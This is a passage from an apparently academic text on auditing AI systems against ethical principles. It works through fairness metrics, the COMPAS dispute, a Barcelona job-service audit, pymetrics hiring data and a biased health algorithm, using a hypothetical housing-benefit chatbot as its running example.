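Applying the approach to the housing chatbot reveals a problem that is not in the table. Suppose a cleaner who is paid in cash asks whether she qualifies. The chatbot correctly replies that she does and should upload three payslips. She has no payslips, and the reply does not mention that a letter from her employer would do. The reply counts as correct in the fairness test, but she still cannot claim. A capability question would be whether residents with irregular work, limited English and only a phone can complete a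 valid claim after using the chatbot. To answer it, the auditor would have to watch such residents use the chatbot and try to claim.

Defenders of principles can reply that an auditor does not need to find a principle inside the software, only to derive a requirement from it and check whether the model, documents and staff together meet that requirement. Principles can set the agenda for an audit without being precise. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that AI principles are vague, but regard them as a "North Star" for evaluation while more formal standards are lacking.

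The capability approach also leaves much to the auditor's judgement. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that a government should secure a threshold level of each for every citizen, but Ratti and Graves note that it is unclear where the threshold lies. An auditor who adopts her list still has to decide what it requires of a benefit office and how many residents must succeed. Some concerns are easier to identify from a principle. If the city secretly kept every conversation for ten years, residents might go on claiming benefits as before. A capability theorist could argue that the secret record reduces their freedom, but an auditor using a privacy principle would not need that argument to include the record in the audit.

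The objection therefore seems strongest as a correction to the second and third steps, where the auditor says what a principle requires and who could be harmed. Fairness is a reason to check how well the chatbot serves residents with poor English, and correct answers alone are too low a standard because these residents may not be able to act on them. The auditor could add a trial in which residents from both groups try to complete a claim with the chatbot's help, and decide in advance how large a gap between their success rates is acceptable.

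## Reviews of the measures used to test ethical principles

Computer scientists have published hundreds of measures, so an auditor who has turned a principle into a question rarely has to invent one, but few of them fit the principle closely. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) observes that ethical guidelines address a system as a whole but offer no way to quantify their requirements, while technical tools measure only isolated aspects. Several research teams have reviewed what the published measures cover, how audit studies define the principles behind them, and whether the formulas work.

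### How researchers collected 791 measures

For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed computing papers that measure how well an AI system respects any of 11 principles: fairness, transparency, privacy, trust, responsibility, beneficence, non-maleficence, freedom and autonomy, sustainability, solidarity, and dignity. The principles come from a 2019 comparison of 84 sets of AI guidelines.

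*Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes the procedure more fully. The team's first searches returned up to 8,000 results for common principles such as fairness, and far too many were irrelevant. The researchers tried 108 search queries and kept 22, which produced 1,677 papers from two databases. Reference lists added 310 papers, some from as early as 2011, and three experts recommended 40 more. After screening titles and abstracts, the team read 593 papers in full and kept 257. Many of these contained several measures, so the final set has 791 measures.

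For each measure, the researchers recorded the principle it tests, the part of the system it examines, any criterion for judging the result, a hazard and a harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a model that makes more errors for one group. The harm is what people then experience, such as losing a benefit. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and resolved their differences, and the lead researcher coded most of the rest. The figures on harms therefore depend more on the team's judgement than the figures on principles do.

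The set also leaves out measures from the social sciences unless a computing paper used them. The database search ended in August 2023, and the analysis focused on systems that were each built for one application, so it provides little information about newer tests for general-purpose chatbots.

### Which principles and harms the measures cover

Four principles account for about 90 per cent of the measures. The table shows the distribution Rismani and colleagues found. Some measures count towards more than one principle or system part.

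| Principle | Share of all measures | Part of the system most often measured | Main kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 46.4% | Model or output (87.5% of fairness measures) | Lost opportunities, demeaning portrayals or worse service for some groups |
| Transparency | 21.1% | Model or output (67.7%) | Harm to society, here mostly through lost information |
| Privacy | 14.2% | Input data (63.4%) | Harm to relations between people, which includes privacy violations |
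| Trust | 10.6% | The user's interaction with the output (96.4%) | Harm to relations between people or to society |
| The other seven together | About 10% | The user's interaction with the output (62.0%) | Harm to relations between people or to society |

These shares reflect how much researchers have worked on each principle, not how well it can be tested. Sustainability has only 17 measures, but 15 of them cover the full system, for example by adding up its energy use. Fairness has 367, but most assess only the model or its output. An auditor of the housing-benefit chatbot could apply dozens of these fairness measures without learning what clerks do with a wrong summary.

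The auditor's main fairness question is whether residents who write in non-standard English get equally correct answers. If they don't, the problem is called quality-of-service harm, and only 53 measures address it. Five of those measures examine how users interact with the output, and none covers the full system.

The team found no measures for violence that technology makes easier, such as an abusive partner reading a resident's saved conversation with the chatbot. It also found none for cultural, socio-economic or political harm to society. For example, no measure in the set is designed to detect whether fewer poor tenants would claim what they are owed if many cities replaced their advice desks with chatbots.

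Even where measures exist, their connection to harm is mostly assumed. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. The HONEST score, for instance, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It identifies a hazard, but it doesn't measure whether anyone read those sentences or how they affected readers. The papers also didn't discuss how to use their measures for long-term monitoring, apart from a few that tracked energy use or emissions over time.

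The auditor will usually have to supply the criterion too. Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9 per cent) had an explicit criterion, and few of those papers discussed what the threshold should be. For example, some transparency papers require explanations to be "stable" but leave the practitioner to decide how much a stable explanation may change.

### How audit studies define the principles

Fairness also dominates research on auditing itself. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) reviewed 93 studies of ethics-based auditing published before March 2022, selected from 3,331 search results. About nine in ten discussed justice or fairness, more than half discussed transparency, and about a quarter discussed privacy. None discussed dignity, solidarity or sustainability. The two reviews support each other, but they used the same list of principles and overlapping databases,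 so both could have missed some of the same things.

Studies that name the same principle often mean different things by it. Some define transparency as making information available to the people who use a system, and others define it as the degree to which a model is understandable by itself. A city that publishes a clear guide to its chatbot could meet the first definition but fail the second if nobody can follow how the model arrives at a reply. Definitions of accountability range from being answerable for a system's effects, and open to sanctions for them, to reporting the system's performance for each demographic group. The latter is close to what other researchers call fairness.

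Laine and colleagues sorted 31 such definitions, covering fairness, bias, transparency and accountability, by whether they emphasise social or technical aspects and whether they emphasise processes or outcomes. Fourteen were social and about process, such as how a system's designers take different groups into account. Only two were technical and about outcomes. One of these was the familiar statistical definition of fairness, which requires some rate to be roughly equal across groups. The reviewers acknowledge that many definitions could fit in more than one category, so the exact counts matter little.

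Audit researchers mostly describe principles in terms of how organisations build and run systems, whereas the 791 measures mostly describe models and outputs. Laine and colleagues suggest that bias gets so much attention because it suits formal definitions and technical remedies. An auditor who tests a promise of fair procedure with the most readily available fairness metric may measure something other than whether the procedure is fair.

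### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a favourable outcome, such as a job interview or an approved claim. The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group, usually the most advantaged one. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

Suppose clerks who use the chatbot's summaries approve 300 of 500 claims from residents who write standard English and 90 of 200 claims from other residents. The selection rates are 60 and 45 per cent, and the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The auditor should investigate, but the ratio does not show that the office is unfair, because it does not account for who qualified. A smaller share of the second group may have met the income limit. Conversely, the ratio could be 1 even if the office refused qualified people in one group and approved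 the same number of unqualified people in that group.

The ratio is also unstable in small samples. With ten claims per group, seven approvals against five give a ratio of 0.71, and one more approval in the second group raises it to 0.86. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. If the office approves 90 per cent of one group's claims and 80 per cent of another's, the approval ratio is 0.89, which suggests little disparity, but the office rejects the second group's claims twice as often.

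The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its own interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. An attorney interviewed by SHRM, a human-resources association, said that the opinion had not changed the statute and that private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact.

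An ethics auditor can still use the ratio, since her criterion comes from the city's promises, not from American employment law. But she needs her own reason for choosing 0.80. A benefit office whose decisions determine whether people can pay their rent might well need a stricter limit.

### Whether the metrics themselves work

A measure's formula can also be faulty. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, which suggest items such as jobs or scientific papers to users. Researchers have used more than 30 of these metrics, and the mathematics alone is enough to show that some are flawed.

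Some metrics are undefined for certain inputs because they require division by zero, as the disparate impact ratio does when the reference group's selection rate is zero. Other metrics have a misleading range. For example, a metric's scale may run from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) even though no possible input scores below 0.3 or above 0.6. A score of 0.5 then looks middling but is two thirds of the way from the best attainable score to the worst. Rampisela and colleagues corrected several metrics by rescaling them so that 0 and 1 correspond to the fairest and least fair possible cases.

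A more dangerous fault is a score that stays close to "fair" whatever the system does. The researchers also found metrics that largely duplicate one another, so an audit that reports three favourable scores may have only one piece of evidence. Metrics of fairness between groups could not replace metrics of fairness between individuals. Two groups of residents could have identical average results while similar people within each group get very different advice.

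The researchers turn these findings into five questions to ask about any metric: which inputs break it, what its range means, which inputs produce its extreme values, how sensitive it is to change, and whether it merely repeats an existing metric. An auditor can answer most of them before collecting data, by calculating the metric for invented cases that range from perfectly fair to grossly unfair. If the score hardly changes across these cases, she should choose another metric.

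The evidence comes from recommender systems and the team's own earlier work, so it doesn't establish how many of the 791 measures are defective. The auditor's measure for the chatbot, the difference between two shares of correct answers, passes these checks because it is zero when the shares are equal, can reach its extremes and changes with every additional error.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known disagreement over a measure concerned COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated in 2016. ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool had labelled high-risk. It found a racial disparity and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending whatever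 the defendant's race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute and describes a later analysis with an auditing tool called AVOIR, which supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

The two sides were measuring different things. The false positive rate is the chance that someone who would not have reoffended is wrongly labelled high-risk. A judge looking at a high-risk label mainly needs to know how often such labels are right. For a yes-or-no label, this is the precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. Equal precision across groups is the closest counterpart to calibration for such a label. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the base rate is the share of the whole group who reoffend.

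In the following invented example, a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups that differ only in their base rates. Its precision and true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Others whom the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
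| Precision | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| People whom the tool does not flag | 500 (50%) | 800 (80%) |

The tool's predictions are fair by two measures and unfair by two others. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If not being flagged is the favourable outcome, the disparate impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, which fails the four-fifths rule.

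### Why a better model does not settle the dispute

The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. Suppose a fraction *p* of a group reoffends, the true positive rate is *t* and the precision is *v*. The tool correctly flags a fraction *tp* of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones, so it wrongly flags a fraction *tp*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the fraction who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives:

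false positive rate = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, only the last factor can differ. It equals 1 at a base rate of 50 per cent and 0.25 at a base rate of 20 per cent, so the false positive rates differ by a factor of four. If the tool correctly identifies any reoffenders, the false positive rates can be equal only when the base rates are equal or the precision is perfect.

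A better model reduces the harm but doesn't remove the conflict. If precision and true positive rate both rise to 0.95, the false positive rates fall to 5 per cent in group A and 1.25 per cent in group B. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75, but group A's rate is still four times group B's. Suppose the developer instead redesigned the tool to make the false positive rates match, so that it wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the non-reoffenders in group A, or 25 people, and still caught 400 reoffenders. A flag would then be right 94 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent of the time in group B, so judges would be wrong to treat a flag the same way in both groups.

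An auditor should check whether the base rates are accurate before accepting the conflict as unavoidable. Police records count arrests, and if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference in reoffending. The American health-care algorithm had a similar flaw because it predicted cost instead of need. Better data may narrow the gap between base rates, but the conflict will persist if any gap remains.

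### Choosing a measure and reporting its rival

The auditor has to choose which measure matters most to equalise across groups, and should base the choice on who suffers from each error. Suppose half of the residents who question the chatbot in non-standard English qualify for housing benefit, compared with a fifth of other residents, and the chatbot's "you probably qualify" has a precision and true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups. It misses 20 per cent of eligible residents in each group, but wrongly encourages 20 per cent of ineligible residents in the first group and only 5 per cent in the second.

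If the chatbot discourages an eligible resident from applying, she may lose help with her rent and never discover the mistake. If it encourages an ineligible resident and a clerk catches the error, she only wastes an afternoon on a claim. The true positive rate then seems the better main measure. But if clerks tend to copy the chatbot's summaries, ineligible residents may receive money that the city later demands back, and the false positive rate becomes much more important. The choice of measure depends partly on how the office works, so the auditor can't make it by looking at the model alone.

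The auditor should choose and justify the measure before testing, as with the criterion. Her report should give results for both the chosen measure and its main alternative. Here, she would report that the chatbot identifies eligible residents equally well in both groups but wrongly encourages one group four times as often as the other. She should also publish four counts for each group: correct and incorrect answers of "you probably qualify", and correct and incorrect answers of "you probably don't". A tenants' association that prefers another measure can then calculate it from these counts without repeating the audit.

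### Principles that resist measurement

The available numbers are a poor guide to some principles, such as contestability. Laine and colleagues note that the European Commission's expert group treats the ability to contest decisions and seek redress as the procedural side of fairness. An auditor could count appeals against decisions that involved the chatbot, but a low count might mean either that the decisions are good or that residents do not know how to appeal.

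A test of the procedure would be more informative. With the city's agreement, the auditor could submit a dozen invented disputes by phone, by letter and online, some in halting English. She might require that each dispute reach, within ten working days, someone with the authority to change the decision, and that the reply give reasons. She could then read the case files of real disputes to see whether the reviewer looked at the original conversation and the office corrected the claim. Interviews with residents, including some who gave up, could reveal obstacles that the files don't record. Twenty interviews can show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how many people it affects.

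Dignity is even harder to test, although Rismani and colleagues found measures for it, such as questionnaires that ask whether people feel objectified or treated as less than fully human. These are among 137 measures that rely on users' reports of their perceptions. The researchers found it difficult to tell which harms such measures indicate, but they warn that ignoring the measures could mean overlooking harm that users experience. A resident might call the chatbot respectful because its tone is polite, even though it made her describe her partner's violence three times before giving her a phone number.

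The auditor can turn part of the principle into a firm requirement, for example that no resident should have to describe violence to the chatbot to reach a person. She can check this by trying the chatbot and reading the city's instructions for it. For the rest of the principle, she could interview residents about how the exchange felt and have two people separately compare a sample of conversations with a written description of degrading treatment. If the two readers often disagree, she should report the disagreement and quote the disputed exchanges, with the residents' consent and without identifying details, instead of averaging the verdicts into a dignity score.

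## Audits that use the records of a system in use

In an audit of operational records, the auditor takes stored decisions, such as shortlists, risk scores or approved claims, sorts them by the group each person belongs to, and compares the results. The records already reflect misspellings, missing documents and hurried clerks, so she doesn't have to guess what real use looks like, as she would if she wrote her own test questions.

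The drawback of these records is that they don't come from a controlled comparison. In a matched test of the housing-benefit chatbot, two residents have the same household facts and differ only in how they write, so a consistent gap in correct answers must come from the writing. If the office's records show that clerks approve fewer claims from residents who write non-standard English, those residents may have higher incomes, the chatbot may have advised them badly, or the clerks may have treated them more strictly. The auditor can narrow the possibilities by comparing claims with similar incomes and household sizes, but only if the office recorded both.

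### A public job service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers from a register of job seekers. Its analysts search the register with TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026), who works at Eticas and also wrote the EDPB checklist, audited the service using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a candidate considered for five jobs appears five times.

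She followed the process through seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords and runs a search. The analyst then picks a shortlist from the profiles TalentClue returns, and the employer interviews and hires. Little of this was recorded. Analysts kept no record of their keywords or their reasons for passing over candidates. TalentClue lets them filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The supplier did not disclose its matching and ranking logic, or any fairness tests, to the agency or the auditors.

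Audits of a whole process like this are still uncommon. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

An auditor who compared only the first and last stages in Barcelona would have missed the differences between women and men that Galdón-Clavell found by looking at shortlisting and splitting the records by pay and hours. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of hired ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. The last column gives the disparate impact ratio, with men as the reference group.

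| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs are below the usual warning threshold of 0.80. If women and men were equally likely to be shortlisted, gaps this large would occur less than once in a thousand times.

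Pay also differed before shortlisting, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 for vacancies matched with women's profiles and €17,639 for those matched with men's. The gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so women's tendency to work in different sectors does not explain all of it. Shortlisting also increased the gender imbalance in some sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of matched candidates but 14.6 per cent of shortlisted ones. In health care, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points from 70.7 per cent.

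The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found the omission by comparing the register with official labour-force statistics. She gives three possible explanations: older people did not register, employers' requirements and analysts' searches excluded them, or someone cut them from the data. A complete absence over five years looks more like the result of a rule or a data-cleaning step than of many analysts' choices. The agency could not use these records to check how it treats older job seekers.

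### How firm the Barcelona findings are

Galdón-Clavell calls a finding robust if it rests on more than 100,000 records, holds within subgroups and has less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance. She calls it indicative if the group is small or another explanation remains possible. By these definitions, the results on pay and hours are robust.

Her result for non-binary candidates is in the second. Analysts shortlisted them in 3.51 per cent of cases, against 11.89 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.295. But there are only 285 such records, so the rate represents ten shortlistings. She adds that analysts forwarded none of these candidates to an employer. This is much weaker evidence than the gap in shortlisting, because forwarding was rare for everyone. At the rate for Spanish candidates, 0.518 per cent, one or two of the 285 would be expected to go forward, and there would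 be a roughly 23 per cent chance that none did.

The result on origin is also indicative. Analysts shortlisted Spanish candidates in 10.27 per cent of cases, candidates from other EU countries in 5.80 per cent and those from outside the EU in 6.48 per cent. The country is missing from 14.5 per cent of records, and the data don't show how well candidates speak Spanish or Catalan. The figures for the non-EU group are also inconsistent. The paper gives the group's size as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077 per cent, but one person out of 242 would be 0.41 per cent. One of the two figures probably counts something else.

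Even the robust findings rest on incomplete records. Gender is missing from 24 per cent of them, and none contain information on qualifications, skills or experience. Men's shortlisting rates in all three salary bands are lower than their overall rate of 11.89 per cent, which suggests that many records also lack a salary. The near-equal hiring figures also call for caution, because the agency does not systematically find out what employers decide.

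Without data on experience, the auditor cannot tell whether analysts passed over equally qualified women or whether fewer women met the employers' requirements. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, since analysts choose whom to match with a vacancy. Her claim seems too strong, because a profile may state the hours a person wants. In her limitations section, however, she accepts that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

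Funding also limited the audit. An EU research project on discrimination in recruitment paid for it on the condition that it cover only bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell had identified privacy and governance as risks that warranted follow-up, but she did not assess them. She states this openly; otherwise, readers could assume that the audit had found no privacy problems.

### Hiring tools that pass when the data are pooled

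A much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), found the same masking effect in commercial hiring tools. It used data from the vendor pymetrics on 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (June 2026) publicised the study.

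Applicants assessed by pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and trust. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and applicants who score above 0.5 are recommended. Employers typically reject the others without a human looking at their applications.

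The vendor says it tries to remove bias from every model, and its own researchers had earlier found no difference between groups large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all applications. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants, the lowest of the four, was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants.

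They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They found that 10.62 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32 per cent had one on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black people and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group for each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

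The figure of 26 per cent is a share of Black applicants' applications, but two articles for general readers, the university's own and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), report it as a share of the applicants. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.70 per cent, applied to at least one such position.

Pooling results from different jobs can hide a difference between groups, as an invented example shows. A vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, and the same number of each for a finance job. It recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 70 white applicants for the finance job. Overall, it recommends 60 per cent of Black applicants and 65 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.92. In finance alone, the ratio is 0.57. The warehouse results don't help a Black applicant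 who wants to work in finance. Even so, the worked example in New York City's rules for bias audits appears to merge data from several employers.

An auditor who splits the data and makes enough comparisons will find some large gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues had 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, and 136 of these showed adverse impact before any correction for the number of tests. About 82 remained after a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions at 5 per cent or less. The main results from Barcelona would also hold under a strict correction for up to 50 comparisons. An auditor should still decide in advance how to divide the records, for the same reason that she fixes the criterion in advance.

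The data also let researchers follow the same person from one employer to the next, which no single employer could have done from its own files. Ten per cent of people who applied to four positions got a negative recommendation for all four. The figure would be about 3 per cent if each position independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the average rate. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor result can affect several applications.

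For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if each firm decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful human recruiters might well reject the same weak candidates too. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much of the repeated rejection comes from firms using the same vendor.

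The cause of the racial differences is also unknown. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predict job performance, and they did not see whom the employers hired. About 62 per cent of applicants had not identified themselves as belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them underestimate the problem, since there were many positions they could not test. This is plausible for the number of affected positions, but the rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

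The study was possible because pymetrics volunteered the data, under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from volunteering data.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a difference if they have fuller records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to study the American algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The records included the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later outcomes. The full paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

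The hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the score to the patient's doctor, who considered whether to enrol the patient. The researchers first checked the algorithm's predictions of medical spending, which were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

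They then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients, so accurate predictions of spending understated how ill Black patients were. The developer had already excluded race from the inputs, but this could not prevent the problem.

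The study's best-known figure, the rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This required information about patients' actual health, which no algorithm has in advance. In a more practical test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 per cent Black when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, but a hospital should not expect it to reach 46.5 per cent.

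Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but chosen them at random. An auditor should not assume that human review corrects for a badly chosen target.

Two of the paper's four authors later helped organisations look for the same fault elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call it label choice bias and describe it as the most common kind of bias they have found in health care. Before auditors touch the data, they are told to write down the ideal target (what the algorithm should predict to support the decision) and the actual target (the variable it does predict). For example, a clinic may want to know who will carelessly skip an appointment, but its model may predict any missed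 appointment, including those of patients who had no transport.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to also establish who chose the system's objective, which alternatives those people considered and what would happen without automation. They argue that an audit that omits these questions can lend authority to a political choice that nobody examined, which they call "bias laundering".

The developer's choice had some justification. The care programme aimed partly to reduce costs, insurers' data on spending were complete, and non-profit hospitals and universities used similar algorithms. No alternative is perfect either. Diagnoses of chronic conditions also depend on access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor to get one. The *Playbook* recommends checking the scores against several measures of need, each with different weaknesses. Statistical tools can help with the comparison, though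 someone still has to propose the possible targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to 1,024 records from the same kind of health data to find the least biased of three targets.

The city could make a similar mistake with its chatbot. Suppose managers judge it by the share of conversations that end without a call to the benefit office, because this share is easy to calculate and fewer calls save staff time. A resident who gives up in frustration then counts as a success. The chatbot might score equally well for every group, even though residents with poor English give up far more often. The auditor should ask for the document that records the city's choice of measure, and compare a sample of "successful" conversations with the benefits those residents later claimed.

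### Monitoring between audits

An audit's result can also go out of date quickly. In the Barcelona records, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the service.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent, probably because more people applied for each vacancy. If the rates for men and women were equally far from those averages, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. Had the ratio stayed at 0.69, the fall in the overall rate would still have cut the gap to about 3.3 percentage points, roughly half its original size. Monitoring only the gap in percentage points would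 therefore have exaggerated the progress.

Galdón-Clavell proposes that operators monitor fairness continuously, in addition to independent audits. They could then notice a growing disparity while they can still act on it, and the next auditor would have a longer record. The argument is sound, but her evidence supports it less directly than she suggests, because she discovered the trend years later from stored records, without any monitoring. The job seekers of 2017 lacked someone to look at the data at the time. Her employer sells AI audits and could benefit if monitoring became a requirement.

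Monitoring has difficulties that a single audit avoids. Vadlamani and colleagues, who also favour monitoring, point out that the correct answer to a case may arrive late or never, and that automated filtering of live data introduces its own errors. They add that operators must fix faults quickly in a system people are using, so they usually cannot retrain the whole model. For the housing chatbot, a computer can count abandoned conversations, but a benefit specialist has to judge whether the advice was right. If each reply takes five minutes to check, a monthly sample of 200 takes about 17 hours of a specialist's time.

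That sample is still too small for the main fairness question. With 100 replies from each group and about 90 per cent of them correct, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 8 percentage points, while the permitted gap is 3. The margin falls to about 2.4 points only after a year, with 1,200 replies from each group. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. The city would do better to use the monthly sample to catch a sudden, large deterioration, for example after a new model version, and leave small differences to the yearly audit.

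Monitoring also depends on data that the developer may not have. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they reach the market (Galdón-Clavell reports that the EU has postponed this obligation to December 2027), but the operator holds most of the evidence about outcomes. TalentClue's supplier does not see why an analyst rejected a candidate, and the agency does not see how the platform ranked that candidate. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies' contracts guarantee them access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing. That would solve the agency's lack of information, but the analysts would still have to start recording their searches and decisions.

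Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. The *Playbook* suggests a senior "steward" who keeps a list of the organisation's algorithms and arranges recurring audits. If the steward works for the city, the outside auditor should check the monitoring, including which alarms staff dismissed and why.

### What the housing office could learn from its records

An auditor can answer some questions better from the city's records than from any test. The records can show how often clerks changed a summary before deciding a claim, whether approval rates for one group fell in the month after an update, and how many real households a known error affected. An auditor can find the error with a prompt set (a collection of inputs sent to the system), but needs the records to count those households.

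The auditor should be much more careful with claims about blame. If approval rates fell after an update, the cause might be the new model, a change in the benefit rules or a new team of clerks. She could compare offices that received the update at different times, or check whether approval rates also fell among residents who never used the chatbot. These comparisons make one explanation more likely than another but rarely rule out the rest.

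The records leave out residents who never used the chatbot. But the auditor can tell whether a group is missing by comparing the chatbot's users with census estimates of low-income tenants, much as Galdón-Clavell compared job seekers with the labour force. If pensioners make up a fifth of those tenants but a twentieth of the users, something is keeping them away, and the auditor will have to talk to pensioners to find out what it is.

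The city can also plan ahead so that it can use its future records to identify causes. When the supplier offers a new version and nobody yet knows whether it is better, the city could randomly assign half of conversations to the old version and half to the new one for a month. Because residents would get a version at random, a clear difference in their later claims would be hard to explain by anything except the chatbot.

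## Case studies, interviews and compliance counts of audit practice

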